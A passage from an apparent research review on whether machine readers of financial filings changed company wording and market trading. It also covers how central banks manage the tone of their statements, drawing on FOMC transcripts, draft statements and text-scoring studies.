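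Analysts seem to have benefited from the detailed tagging of footnotes. *Can XBRL detailed tagging of footnotes improve financial analysts' information environment?* reports that their forecasts of next-quarter earnings became more accurate, and closer to one another, after the tagging began. However, the recovery from the financial crisis may have made earnings easier to forecast anyway.

Ordinary investors mostly ignored the tagged files. Guo and Yu found that people used the web version of 10-Ks much more often than the structured data. Any benefit to small investors probably came through analysts, data vendors and, later, AI tools. Rules adopted in 2018 have since merged the two versions by phasing in Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the document that people read (SEC, 2026). Comparisons across companies are still limited because a company may create its own tag when no standard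 one fits. These custom tags made up 17 percent of all tags in 2024, according to an SEC analysis reported by XBRL US (2025).

### Faster trades and wider spreads

Profitable trades also come sooner after filings that machines download more. Cao and colleagues measured the time between a filing's appearance on EDGAR and the first profitable trade. They counted a purchase as profitable if it was below the share price fifteen minutes after the filing, and a sale if it was above, ignoring trading costs. For each standard deviation increase in machine downloads, that trade came 13.3 to 21.8 seconds sooner. The effect was stronger for more machine-readable filings, which suggests that formatting affects how quickly software can process them.

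Faster trading benefits slow readers. Once early traders have moved the price, someone who buys an hour later pays a price that already reflects much of the news, even if they haven't read it.

People who trade in the first few minutes after a filing may do worse. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price buyers offer for a share and the lowest price sellers will accept. Cao and colleagues compared spreads in the fifteen minutes before and after each filing. The spread widened by an extra 0.14 percentage points for each standard-deviation increase in machine downloads.

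Suppose a dealer will buy a share at $49.90 and sell it at $50.10. A new filing contains a footnote implying that the share is worth $51. A fund's software finds the footnote within seconds, the fund buys at $50.10, and the dealer loses 90 cents a share. The dealer cannot tell which customers have read the filing, so the natural defence is to quote all of them a wider gap between the two prices. An investor who is selling only because they need cash then gets a worse price.

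On a $50 share, the extra spread comes to 7 cents, which is about 19 percent of the median spread in the sample but only 3.3 percent of the average, presumably because a few rarely traded shares have very wide spreads. A buyer or seller pays roughly half of the extra spread, a trivial cost for a small investor who trades a few times a year.

Filings with higher machine readability did not show a significant widening of their own. The problem therefore seems to be that only some investors have the software, and it should shrink if everyone gets a capable machine reader.

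### Whether AI tools close the gap

Governance Intelligence's *Retail investors push back SEC plan cut quarterly reporting requirements* describes a survey in which 83 percent of retail investors said they read earnings reports occasionally, rarely or never. A free tool that can explain a report in a minute might help these investors more than it helps a fund that already employs analysts.

The most persuasive evidence that ChatGPT helps retail investors comes from its outages. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study in which Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou used ChatGPT to score the tone of 19 years of earnings calls. Short sellers, professionals who bet on falling prices, were trading in line with these scores long before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Retail investors were not, but they began to almost immediately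 after its release. The pattern nearly vanished during outages, which a general change in retail trading habits would not explain.

Trading in line with a score does not necessarily make money, although the researchers found that ChatGPT's scores predicted share returns better than FinBERT's. Martin thinks the gap between ordinary and professional investors could still widen or narrow, because the professionals' tools are improving too.

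Studies of trading costs have reached opposite results. At the University at Buffalo, Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh scored companies by how much useful insight an AI system could extract from their filings for a non-expert. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* reports that trading costs and signs of informed trading fell at high-scoring companies after ChatGPT's release. These companies tended to have detailed, complex filings, so the result is close to what the optimists predict. However, the effect was weaker for bad news, which a company would want to hide, than for good news.

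Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1.7 million questions that users put to a large Chinese AI platform in the first half of 2024. More questions about a company were associated with more signs of informed trading and lower liquidity, meaning that its shares cost more to trade. The researchers do not claim that the questions caused this. People ask more when a company is in the news, and bid-ask spreads may widen then anyway. The Buffalo study makes the more useful comparison of the two, between companies whose filings give AI a lot to explain and those whose filings give it little.

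Ordinary investors who already know some finance seem to get the most out of AI. In HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*, two of the researchers behind the Chinese study write that users who mentioned financial measures asked more analytical questions. Only 3.3 percent of all questions were requests for a summary. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors in the United States for *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*. About 47 percent had used AI for investing, and those with more financial education used it for harder tasks and with more kinds of sources.

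LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes an experiment from December 2024 in which AI summaries of earnings calls improved forecasts of the next year's earnings by about 18 percent for sophisticated participants and 7 percent for the others. The gap between the two groups therefore grew. Three of the experiment's five authors had also written *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), which reported that AI summaries picked out the useful information in padded filings. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev withdrew that paper in October 2025 after a co-author failed to reproduce its key results. The later experiment is separate work, but an independent replication would be useful.

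AI may also make people overconfident. Liu and Liu cite a 2026 experiment by Croom in which using an AI assistant raised investors' confidence in their information advantage more than it improved their judgment.

Professionals have benefited too. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds using generative AI outperformed, and that their use of it made prices more efficient but at first increased the information gap between traders. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found less consistent gains for brokerage analysts. AI enriched their reports, but its effect on their decisions depended on their workload and how much information they could absorb. So ordinary investors probably understand companies better than they did before 2022, but there is little sign yet that they are catching up with the best-equipped funds.

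### Clear format and candid content

The optimistic argument is weakest where it infers honesty from format. None of the five components of machine readability depends on what a company admits. A filing could score equally well whether management reported that demand had weakened or that it had "stayed resilient". XBRL tags make the numbers in the accounts easier to find and compare, but they do not make an executive's explanation of them franker.

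Prose may even become harder to read as data improve. Li, Zhu and Zuo, in *Reporting Technologies and Textual Readability*, found that the annual reports of the first companies to adopt XBRL became harder to read after the rule took effect. These companies were not necessarily hiding anything, since companies that add more figures may also add more explanation. But the finding counts against the expectation that making reports clearer for machines will make them clearer for people. Extra numbers can also be noise that investors have to sift through, a limit of Blankespoor's count that the 2012 draft acknowledges.

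Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, confirmed that clarity for people and clarity for machines are separate. In filings from 2024, longer documents tended to be more accessible to machines, with a rank correlation of 0.35 (0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly). The largest companies' reports were harder for people to read but contained more structured data.

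Du and Tang also tested what makes a filing easy for AI to use. They put 432 numerical questions to six language models and varied how the models received the evidence. The models answered 47.2 percent correctly when a keyword search picked passages from the web version of a filing, 99.5 percent when given exactly the right passage, and 99.6 percent when given the same facts in XBRL. The tags therefore added almost nothing once a model had the right evidence. This is encouraging for companies that want investors to find a figure, but it also suggests that a company could meet every formatting rule and still make a figure hard to find, at least for readers who rely on simple search tools.

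Companies with something to hide may not make their filings easier for machines to read. Cao and colleagues found that filings with more complex language also tended to be less machine-readable, and that the companies that filed them were less likely to improve readability. Investors could treat poor formatting as a warning sign, but that pressure seems to have the least effect on the companies that most need it. Complex language may still help these companies by delaying price reactions. *The Strategic Gap* (2026), an analysis of 484,796 corporate disclosures, links complex text to slower reactions, though the estimated effect is tiny.

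Better formatting can increase the reward for a flattering tone, because traders rely more heavily on what their software extracts. In the model by Cao and colleagues, a company shades its tone in proportion to $\Sigma_0 / (\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_\eta)$, where $\Sigma_0$ is investors' uncertainty and $\Sigma_\eta$ is the extraction error. If both equal 1, the fraction is 0.5. If cleaner formatting cuts the error to 0.25, the fraction rises to 0.8 and the company shades its tone 60 percent more. Cao and colleagues report that companies about to raise money tended both to improve their formatting and to shade their tone.

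## The view that tone is managed for human audiences, as central banks do

Central bankers chose their words for effect long before software scored them. In 1987, his first year as chair of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan joked that anyone who found him unduly clear must have misunderstood him. Ben Bernanke, his successor, often described monetary policy as 98 percent talk and 2 percent action. Jefferson (2025), then the Fed's vice chair, quoted both men in his speech *Reading between the Lines?* and said that policymakers had watched their words closely since well before traders used artificial intelligence to analyze them.

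Supporters of the third view think that companies, like central banks, manage their tone for human audiences, and that machine readers have changed it little. Executives with bad results wanted to sound hopeful before anyone counted their negative words, and they still have shareholders, reporters and employees to reassure.

Central banks are a good source of evidence because they admit to managing tone, and some keep full records of how they do it. These records can show how far an institution will adjust its language for human readers. They can't explain why companies reworded their filings after 2011, though, because a company may gain if investors think too well of it, whereas a central bank usually wants investors to expect what it is likely to do.

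### Wording as a policy tool

The Fed became more open gradually. It began issuing a statement after every meeting in 1999, even when it had changed nothing, and started publishing its policymakers' economic projections in 2007. In 2012 it added the "dot plot", an anonymous chart of where each policymaker thinks interest rates should go. Jefferson's two reasons for this shift were that the public can hold a more open central bank to account and that its policy works better when investors understand its thinking.

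Wording can also work against a decision. In October 2022 the ECB raised interest rates by 0.75 percentage points and left its guidance on future rates unchanged, yet markets reacted as if it had turned dovish. The Bundesbank later ran its MILA tool over the press conference statement and found an unusually pessimistic tone, which it thinks may explain the reaction. This is only one case, explained afterwards, but policymakers do worry about being misread. *Reputation for Confidence* (Gáti and Handlan, 2025) quotes Loretta Mester, then president of the Cleveland Fed, who feared at an October 2019 meeting that when the Fed announced unusual measures to help a weak economy, most people would hear only that the economy was weak and might spend less.

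Households are part of the audience too. Jefferson described a randomised trial with nearly 20,000 Americans in which central-bank messages changed people's inflation expectations and then their purchases. Participants reacted more to information from social media, friends and family than to information from traditional media. He also cited research finding that when press coverage departs from the Fed's own words, the coverage has the larger effect on asset prices. Central banks therefore have to consider how reporters will shorten their statements, a problem that existed well before language models were used to summarise them.

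### One sentence, several motives

A rate-setting committee might publish the sentence "Inflation is likely to stay high for some time" for several reasons. Its staff may have forecast inflation of 3 percent next year, and the sentence reports that forecast. Or the committee may want mortgage rates to stay up and hope the sentence will keep them there. Or the members may be evenly split over whether to raise rates, and this is the one sentence they can all accept.

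A central bank may choose its tone to convey a forecast, steer expectations or hide disagreement, and a program that scores tone would give the same sentence the same score in each case. Tone that conveys a forecast is informative to an outside reader. Tone that steers expectations may be too, if the central bank usually does what it hints at. Tone that hides disagreement makes a committee look more certain than it is. A committee can also have several of these motives at once, since it may choose which part of an honest forecast to emphasise.

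### Tone that conveys a forecast

Tone moves with policymakers' forecasts, as it should if it mostly reports what they expect. Gáti and Handlan report that their earlier study found that most of the variation in the language of Fed statements reflects the Fed's forecasts. A gloomier statement would then usually mean a gloomier outlook. This leaves less room for machine readers to have changed the message, although they could still have influenced the choice between two phrases that express the same forecast.

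Tone can even add information that the numbers leave out. Jefferson described research showing that the tone of the text accompanying Fed staff forecasts predicted errors in both the staff's numerical forecasts and those of private forecasters. The tone seems to have reflected the risk of a bad outcome for output, jobs and share prices. A forecaster who thinks that growth will most likely be 2 percent, but could easily be zero, may write down "2 percent" and express the worry in the text.

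The tone of speeches by the ECB's executive board follows the economy in a similar way. The Bundesbank compared MILA's scores for 350 monetary policy speeches from 2011 to 2024 with inflation and growth at the time. When inflation was one percentage point higher, speeches scored 0.06 to 0.13 points more hawkish on the scale from −1 to +1. The lower figures come from comparisons that allow for differences between years. Growth had a smaller effect.

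Part of that link may come from the method. MILA labels each sentence in light of current inflation. For example, it rated a sentence about inflation falling to 1.7 percent as dovish because that was below the 2 percent target. This is a sensible way to read a central bank, but it means the score can rise even when the speaker's wording stays the same.

### Tone that steers expectations

Gáti and Handlan built a model of a central bank that wants people to understand it and knows that they may not. An economic shock, $\omega$, has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The bank cannot observe it directly and sees only a noisy signal:

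$$\theta = \omega + \varepsilon, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The noise, $\varepsilon$, has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, so $H$ is close to 1 when the signal is accurate and close to 0 when it is mostly noise. The researchers call $H$ the bank's confidence. The bank's best estimate of the shock is $H\theta$. The public doesn't know $H$ and relies on its own belief about it, $\bar{H}$, which the researchers call the bank's reputation.

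If the signal is 2 and the bank's confidence is 0.8, the bank estimates the shock at 1.6. If the public thinks the bank's confidence is only 0.4 and the bank announces "we saw 2", the public will conclude that the shock is 0.8, half of what the bank believes. If the bank's reputation were too high, the public would overreact. The bank could exaggerate the signal to correct for this, but in the model the public sometimes discovers the true signal, and after catching the bank in a lie it never believes it again. So the bank tells the truth but adjusts how precise it is, for example by announcing that the signal was "between 1 and 3".

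Unless its signal is zero, the bank can announce the exact signal only if its reputation matches its true confidence. Most older models of central bank vagueness assumed that the bank wanted to trick the public with surprise inflation. In this model, vagueness arises even when the bank and the public want the same thing.

To test the model, Gáti and Handlan used draft statements that the Fed considered and mostly did not publish. Since 2005, the papers for each FOMC meeting have included several drafts, usually three, ranging from the dovish Alternative A to the hawkish Alternative C. The committee almost always chooses B. Gáti and Handlan counted every different wording as a separate draft and found between two and nine per meeting from 2005 to 2018. Some drafts differed by an adjective or two, while others described quite different economies. Many similar drafts suggest that the committee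 was choosing its words finely, while a few very different ones suggest a coarser choice.

They measured confidence by counting words about uncertainty in the meeting transcripts, with fewer such words meaning more confidence. They measured reputation with an index of newspaper articles about uncertainty over monetary policy, where a lower index meant a higher reputation. When confidence was higher, the drafts were closer together and the announcements more precise, as the model predicts. Reputation mattered less than the model predicts. A lower reputation went with more drafts in one analysis, but in a second, which followed the measures over time, precision did not respond to reputation. The choice of index may partly explain this, since reporters can write about uncertain policy without doubting the Fed's forecasts.

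This evidence gives the third view mixed support. The Fed's precision seems to depend more on what it knows than on how the public will react. But the drafts show that the Fed manages its tone openly, with staff preparing competing wordings for policymakers to weigh.

Markets respond to the tone central banks choose. Silva, Moriya and Veyrune (2025), in *From Text to Quantified Insights*, trained a language model to classify sentences from central-bank documents and compared their tone with the price of overnight index swaps. The fixed rate in these contracts reflects the average policy rate that traders expect over the contract's life. In 15 economies from 2015 to 2025, when sentences about the future were one standard deviation more hawkish, one-year swap rates were 0.036 standard deviations higher the next month, after allowing for the current policy rate and inflation. The effect on one-month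 rates was about half as large. The researchers stress that sentences about the past had no significant effect. But the one-year estimate for those sentences was also 0.036, though less precise, so the evidence that the two kinds of sentence differ in effect is weaker than the researchers' emphasis suggests.

Silva and colleagues also found that central banks' language about future risks helped predict the VIX, an index of how much traders expect American share prices to swing. The result was statistically significant for only some of the time spans they tried. If it holds, it is still hard to tell from data like these whether the banks' words calmed or alarmed investors, or whether the banks just saw trouble coming.

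Central bankers also convey tone through their voices. In *The Voice of Monetary Policy* (2023), Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera measured the tone of Fed chairs' voices and how markets responded to it. Market responses can show how listeners reacted, but they cannot establish whether a chair meant to sound cheerful, or for which audience.

### Different tones for different audiences

If central banks manage tone for people, their tone should vary with the audience. Silva and colleagues looked for this variation in 74,882 documents from 169 central banks, containing about 21 million sentences and dating back to 1884. Their model labelled each sentence by topic, main audience, tone and whether it concerned the future or the past. The tone labels included hawkish, dovish, neutral, "confidence-building" and "risk-highlighting". The researchers' net confidence score uses the usual formula for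 hawkish and dovish sentences, but replaces hawkish sentences with confidence-building ones and dovish sentences with risk-highlighting ones. Most central banks score below zero most of the time because they highlight risks more often than they build confidence.

From 2000 to 2025, central banks sounded most reassuring when addressing the general public and most worried when addressing governments. Their tone was closer to neutral when they addressed businesses and the financial sector. In crises such as 2008 and the pandemic, they became relatively more reassuring towards governments and the financial sector, and more cautious towards everyone else. The researchers suggest that banks need confidence to keep lending, so central banks try hardest to steady them when markets are in trouble.

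Differences between audiences accounted for 64 percent of the variation in the score when the researchers averaged across countries and types of document. The share fell to 27 percent when they kept countries and document types separate, and most of the remaining variation was unexplained. Time explained little in any version of the analysis. Silva and colleagues take the stable differences between audiences as a sign of deliberate design.

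Subject matter could be a simpler explanation for some of the pattern. The model infers the audience from the sentence itself, and a sentence that seems meant for the government is often about public debt, which central banks have plenty of reasons to warn about, whoever is reading. A sentence for the public may be more likely to explain that deposits are safe. A cleaner test would compare how the same central bank explained one event, such as a rate rise, to legislators, bankers and the public.

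Audiences also differ in how much they trust a central bank. In *Central Bank Communication in Times of Uncertainty*, Caselli, Charry and colleagues (2026) studied policy statements from eleven European central banks between 2009 and 2025. When inflation became harder to predict, central banks in advanced economies talked more about the future, while those in emerging economies talked more about the past. The researchers think credibility may explain the difference, because promises about future policy have little effect if people don't believe them. Some emerging-economy central banks may also have lacked the tools to say much about the future, since fewer than 10 percent of those in the researchers' wider survey published scenarios.

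### Tone that hides disagreement

The best evidence on hidden disagreement comes from transcripts that most FOMC members did not know existed. From the 1970s, Fed staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but they also kept typed transcripts. Most members learned this in October 1993, while Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, was pressing it to disclose more. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. Members could then expect it to publish future transcripts in the same way, and it formally decided to do so in February 1995. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

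Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used the discovery to study how people speak when they know outsiders will read their words. They compared the four years before it with the four years after, following the 19 members who were on the committee at the time. They expected that members might prepare better, because a transcript would expose anyone who had not done the work, and might also conform more, because a lone dissenter who turns out to be wrong looks foolish.

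The meetings suit this question because they have two main parts. Members first give their views of the economy, which they have prepared over several weeks. Then they discuss what to do about interest rates. When Greenspan was chairman, he spoke first in this second part, so the others had to react to his position on the spot. Better preparation should therefore appear mainly in the economic discussion, and conformity in the policy discussion.

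To measure content, the researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. No one labels the groups in advance. The model found 40, including recognisable ones for inflation, trade and commodity prices, and estimated how much of each member's speech belonged to each group. From these estimates, they could calculate how many subjects a member covered and how closely the member's choice of subjects matched the committee's.

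A simple comparison of before and after has problems. The economy changed, and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed short interruptions. The researchers therefore also compared newer members with more experienced ones. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so newcomers have more to gain or lose from a published transcript. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a young president with a career to make and a family to feed would be more moderate in opposing the Fed's governors. The equation for member $i$ at meeting $t$ is:

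$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \eta\,\text{FedExp}_{it} + \phi\,(\text{Trans}_t \times \text{FedExp}_{it}) + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $y$ is some feature of the member's speech, such as the number of questions asked, and $\text{FedExp}$ is the member's years in the Federal Reserve system. $\text{Trans}$ equals 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. As in the regression for company filings, $\alpha_i$ and $\delta_t$ control for each member's usual style and for anything that affected everyone at a given meeting, including the change in editing. $\phi$ measures how much the effect of experience changed once members knew about the transcripts.

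The table gives both sets of results as percentages of the average before the change. "Newer members" means the extra change for a member with 20 years less experience than a colleague. Estimates in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Counted per member and meeting | Economic discussion, all members | Economic discussion, newer members | Policy discussion, all members | Policy discussion, newer members |
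|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | (+10) | (+1) | +30 | (+17) |
| Separate statements | (−10) | (−6) | −16 | −34 |
| Questions | (−3) | (−3) | −29 | −52 |
| Numbers cited | +53 | +48 | +45 | +78 |

After 1993, members made longer speeches in the policy discussion, with more numbers and less back-and-forth. Newer members changed the most. They also raised subjects in the economic discussion that others had not, which is consistent with better preparation, but they covered fewer subjects in the policy discussion.

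Hansen and colleagues checked their method by testing a false date for the change, October 1990. Almost none of the results were statistically significant, as they had hoped. But in the economic discussion, the estimated rise in numbers cited by newer members was 47.5 percent, nearly the same as the estimate for the real date, though much less precise. Newer members may already have been starting to cite more numbers before the change. The policy discussion gives firmer evidence, because the false date produced an estimated fall there.

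The evidence that members hid disagreement is weaker than the evidence that they changed how they spoke. Ellen Meade had earlier read the transcripts and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal. Hansen and colleagues used her 1,205 records to estimate, from the mix of subjects a member discussed, how likely that member was to agree. For a newer member, this likelihood rose by about 3 percentage points relative to a colleague with 20 more years of experience. The rise was no longer significant when they used 70 topics instead of 40, or when they used Meade's records directly. An older study by Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less dissent after 1993, but it did not compare newer members with more experienced ones.

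Newer members may still have become more useful. The researchers gave members a high influence score if colleagues, especially influential ones, later talked about the same subjects. By this measure, newer members' influence over Greenspan's choice of subjects at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 percent, depending on the formula. This suggests that the newcomers had raised something worth discussing, though it doesn't show that Greenspan agreed with them.

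This episode helps the case for the third view because machines can hardly have played a part in it. Transcripts published after five years are of little use to traders, and the people who might read them were future employers, politicians, journalists and historians. The type of topic model the researchers used dates from 2003, so no member could have had it in mind when speaking in 1993. Human readers alone were enough to change how a committee of experts talked. However, the transcripts record a private meeting, and the committee may have responded differently in the statements it wrote for publication.

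The episode also complicates research by Gáti and Handlan, who measure the Fed's confidence by the uncertain words in transcripts. The transcripts come from years when every speaker knew that the public would eventually read them, so members who wanted to look well informed may have sounded surer than they were.

The Bank of England has tried to encourage preparation without encouraging conformity. Its policy committee debates freely on one day of its meeting and reads prepared statements on the next. Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chair, reviewed the bank's practices in 2014, and in 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years and keeping the first day private.

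### Whether central banks now write for machines

In 2017 Benoît Cœuré, then a member of the ECB's executive board, said in a speech at the Bank of France that central bankers "may one day be tempted" to draft statements and speeches taking into account how algorithms would interpret them. According to GlobalCapital's *Central bankers anticipate talking to robots*, he added that the consequences were not yet understood. He did not suggest that the ECB had started doing this. Christine Lagarde, then head of the International Monetary Fund, had argued that September that good monetary policy involves telling a story, and asked whether machines could be accountable to a young couple who cannot buy a house.

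In February 2025, Jefferson said that "for now" he did not think artificial intelligence was changing how policymakers communicate. He did think it had made prices absorb what they say faster, sometimes within milliseconds. As vice chair, he was well placed to know how the Fed drafted its statements, so his remark is the most direct testimony on the question. But he gave it as an opinion and described no test, and the tools have improved a great deal since. He also said he was interested in text analysis because he wanted to know how people hear and interpret the Fed's messages.

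The Bundesbank expressed more concern in a March 2025 article. It argued that if many traders rely on similar models, they will reach similar readings and put less effort into forming their own. Suppose a hundred funds read an ECB statement independently and ten misjudge it. The other ninety will trade against the mistake. If all hundred use the same model and it misjudges the statement, none of them will. The Bundesbank also describes a situation in which central banks draft with AI and investors read with AI. It warns that the resulting feedback could amplify market movements, and that central banks may find it harder to reach the people they want to address.

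The same article suggests that central banks could use AI to check, before release, whether a text has the tone they intend, and so avoid another October 2022. The check would be meant to help human readers, but if staff revise a draft until the program gives the right score, the program has influenced the wording. Some central banks, including the Bundesbank and the Bank of Canada, already score their texts after publication, so checking drafts would require no new technology. The article does not report that any central bank routinely does this.

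Some recent changes in wording would fit the idea that central banks now write for machines. Silva and colleagues calculated how consistently each policy decision points in one direction. With $H$ hawkish, $D$ dovish and $N$ neutral sentences, their index is:

$$\text{straightforwardness} = \frac{N + |H - D|}{N + H + D}$$

A text with five neutral sentences, four hawkish and one dovish scores 0.8 on the index. If the split is three hawkish and two dovish, the index falls to 0.6, and the text would be harder for a program to classify. The index rose steadily in most groups of countries from 2021 to 2024, as language models were spreading. Central banks in advanced economies have also written simpler sentences in their policy decisions since 2020.

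Both changes have ordinary explanations. Central banks were raising interest rates together to bring down inflation, so most of what they said pointed the same way. The index had fallen sharply in the financial crisis and at the start of the pandemic, when they had reason to keep their options open. Simpler sentences also help human readers. The same difficulty applies to the results from Caselli and colleagues, who found that central banks in advanced economies only began responding to inflation uncertainty with more talk about the future in recent years. The Fed also had a new chair when it cut its statement to 132 words in 2026.

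None of these studies isolates the effect of machine readers on central-bank wording. The third view is therefore well supported for the period before language models, but since then it has rested mostly on what officials say.

### What a test would need

The 1993 discovery suddenly changed who would read the text, and this mattered more to some speakers than to others. Researchers could look for a similar change involving machine readers, which might be the release of a program that many traders adopt. For example, Pfeifer and Marohl published CentralBankRoBERTa in 2023, a language model trained to classify central-bank text. Some central banks would have more reason to care about such a program than others, because more automated trading follows their announcements.

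Researchers would also need a measure that a change in the economy does not affect. One candidate is the gap between how a program scores a text and how trained people score it when they have not seen the program's answer. A worse inflation forecast should make both scores more hawkish and leave the gap about the same. A central bank that writes for the program should remove phrases that the program misreads, and the gap should shrink. For central bank $b$ at time $t$, the test could be:

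$$|\text{program}_{bt} - \text{people}_{bt}| = \beta\,(\text{Exposure}_b \times \text{Post}_t) + \alpha_b + \alpha_t + \varepsilon_{bt}$$

$\text{Exposure}$ is the amount of automated trading around the bank's announcements, and $\text{Post}$ equals 1 after the program's release. A negative $\beta$ would mean that the gap shrank more at central banks with more automated trading. The researchers would have to use the same version of the program throughout, because an improving program would close the gap even if the writers changed nothing.

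Drafts would be better still, because they would show what staff changed. If a central bank kept every version of a statement, along with any scores staff obtained before revising it, researchers could see whether sentences with an unwanted score were more likely to be cut. They could then compare these edits with those from meetings where staff had not used a scoring program. The Fed's alternative statements provide part of this record, because researchers can score the rejected wordings as well as the published one, but cannot tell from them why staff preferred one phrase to another. The meeting transcripts might explain the choice, but they are released after a five-year delay, so those from 2025 will not appear before 2030.

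## Whether machine readers caused the change in company wording

After 2011, companies with many machine downloads cut negative words on the finance list more than other companies did. One view is that machine readers caused the difference, but other things were changing too. The economy was recovering from the financial crisis, the SEC was phasing in tagged data, and lawyers may have been revising the standard language they give clients. Human investors could learn from Loughran and McDonald's findings as easily as programmers could. The word list had also been online since 2009, so companies could have begun responding to it before 2011.

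### Recovery from the financial crisis

A company that closes fewer plants and writes off fewer loans needs fewer negative words. The year and company terms in the regression by Cao and colleagues account for a recovery that all companies shared, but not for a faster recovery at the companies whose filings machines downloaded most. Those companies tended to be large and heavily traded.

The other safeguard, the comparison with the general word list, is weaker than it looks because many of the negative words on that list, such as "tax" and "cost", appear in good years and bad. A recovery would therefore lower the finance count much more than the general count.

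Their own estimates also suggest that the gap between the two lists reflects real trouble as well as choice of words. When the regression includes industry terms, companies that the SEC had caught misstating their accounts used about 67 more negative words from the finance list in a 40,000-word filing, relative to the general list. Bankrupt companies used about 71 more. These figures drop to 21 and 32, and are no longer statistically significant, when the regression compares each company with itself.

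Those figures come from a check in which the researchers added misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives to the regression. (A footnote in their June 2022 draft mentions restatements and restructurings, which do not appear in the table.) The main estimate hardly changed. But few companies go bankrupt or face an SEC case in any year, so the check does little to test whether milder trouble, such as a closed factory, affected the estimate.

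A better reply is that the wording of the most-downloaded and least-downloaded thirds of filings changed in parallel until 2011, including during the crisis. If the crisis had hit heavily downloaded companies harder, their wording should have become more negative than other companies' in 2008 and 2009. The recovery could still have affected the two groups differently even if the crisis hit them equally, but that is less plausible.

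### The tagged-data rule

The last group of companies had to start tagging their figures in 2011, which Cao and colleagues use as their dividing line. The rule covered numbers and didn't require companies to change their sentences. It could still have lowered the share of negative words, because companies put more detail in their footnotes once they had to tag those footnotes, and extra neutral text makes negative words a smaller part of the total.

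However, dilution would lower both counts, and the general-list count did not fall. The order of the phases is also evidence against this explanation. The largest companies had to start tagging first, in 2009, and they tend to have the most machine downloads. If tagging had changed their wording, the most-downloaded third should have diverged from the rest in 2009 or 2010. Cao and colleagues do not make this argument; they mention the rule in a footnote and do not test it as a rival explanation.

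A more direct test would compare companies just above and just below the $5 billion threshold for the first phase. Du and Tang made this comparison to study how tagging affected traffic to filings. In their sample of 173 companies, being above the threshold raised the use of tags by only about 11 percentage points, because many companies below it also adopted them quickly. That difference is too small, and too imprecisely estimated, to show whether machine readers caused a change of a few dozen words.

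Tagging may also have led more software to read filings, and companies may then have reworded their filings for that software. In that case, machine readers would still have caused the change, but the word list would not have triggered it.

### Lawyers and human readers

Lawyers review filings and often start from standard language. The company terms account for a template that never changes, but not for one that a law firm revised in, say, 2012. If that firm's clients were mostly large companies, the revision would look just like a response to machine downloads.

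Cao and colleagues come closest to answering this objection when they argue that machine readability rose too much after 2004 for companies to have been following a fixed template. That is convincing for layout but is little evidence about sentences. It would be more useful to compare clients of the same law firm in the same year, some with many machine readers and some with few, but the researchers do not report doing so. Lawyers may also have told clients what software penalises, as some do now.

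A more serious rival explanation is that companies changed their wording for human investors. Cao and colleagues treat the general list as a measure of how people perceive a text, but "tax" and "liability" do not alarm an experienced analyst, and "restatement" probably does. Loughran and McDonald found that share prices responded to words on the finance list in filings that predate the list, when no program could have been using it. A manager who read their paper would therefore have learned which words investors in general disliked, and might have cut "restatement" to avoid alarming human fund managers.

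The regression only partly controls for other downloads. It lets the effect of machine downloads change after 2011 but gives other downloads a single effect for the whole period. If human readers became more sensitive to tone after 2011, and companies with many machine readers also had many human ones, the estimated effect of machine downloads after 2011 would include some of the companies' response to human readers.

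Adding other downloads multiplied by $\text{Post}$ to the equation would address most of this. If that term's coefficient were near zero and the machine-download coefficient changed little, the human explanation would be much weaker. The equation also assumes that company size affected wording equally before and after 2011, so size should be multiplied by $\text{Post}$ too.

Machine downloads are an imperfect measure of machine reading. They are an upper bound on machine reading of the copies on EDGAR, but they can also understate how many investors use software, because, as Du and Tang point out, a data vendor can download a file once and serve hundreds of clients. Cao and colleagues found some support for the measure, as companies had more machine downloads when more of their shares belonged to hedge funds whose employees listed AI projects on LinkedIn.

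### The list's early circulation

Early circulation of the list cannot explain the result. Companies that used the list in 2009 or 2010 would have changed some of their wording in the "before" period, which would make the estimated change too small.

It does weaken the argument based on the unpredictable publication date, because to explain the break after 2011, that argument must then assume that people noticed the list only once it was in print. The rise in citations supports this assumption, but citations reflect when researchers noticed the list, and companies may have noticed it earlier or later.

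### The release of BERT in 2018

Cao and colleagues looked for a similar response to BERT, whose code and trained model Google released for free in 2018. The SEC's download log had stopped by then, so they used two other measures of machine reading. The simpler one, AI ownership, is the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI-related jobs in the previous five years.

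The weakness of AI ownership as a measure is that investors choose which shares to buy, and those with AI staff may prefer companies whose wording was about to change for other reasons. The second measure is the share of information-technology graduates in the states where a company's investors have their headquarters, weighted by how much of the company's stock each state's investors held. Most investors chose those locations before AI mattered to investing. The researchers also used this measure in their formatting tests.

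Suppose investors in a state where the share is 2 percent hold 60 percent of the stock, and investors in a state where it is 1 percent hold the rest. The company scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. As with formatting, the result could still arise because investors in different states favour different companies. The data on degrees and job advertisements also start in 2011, so neither measure can show what happened before and after the finance word list.

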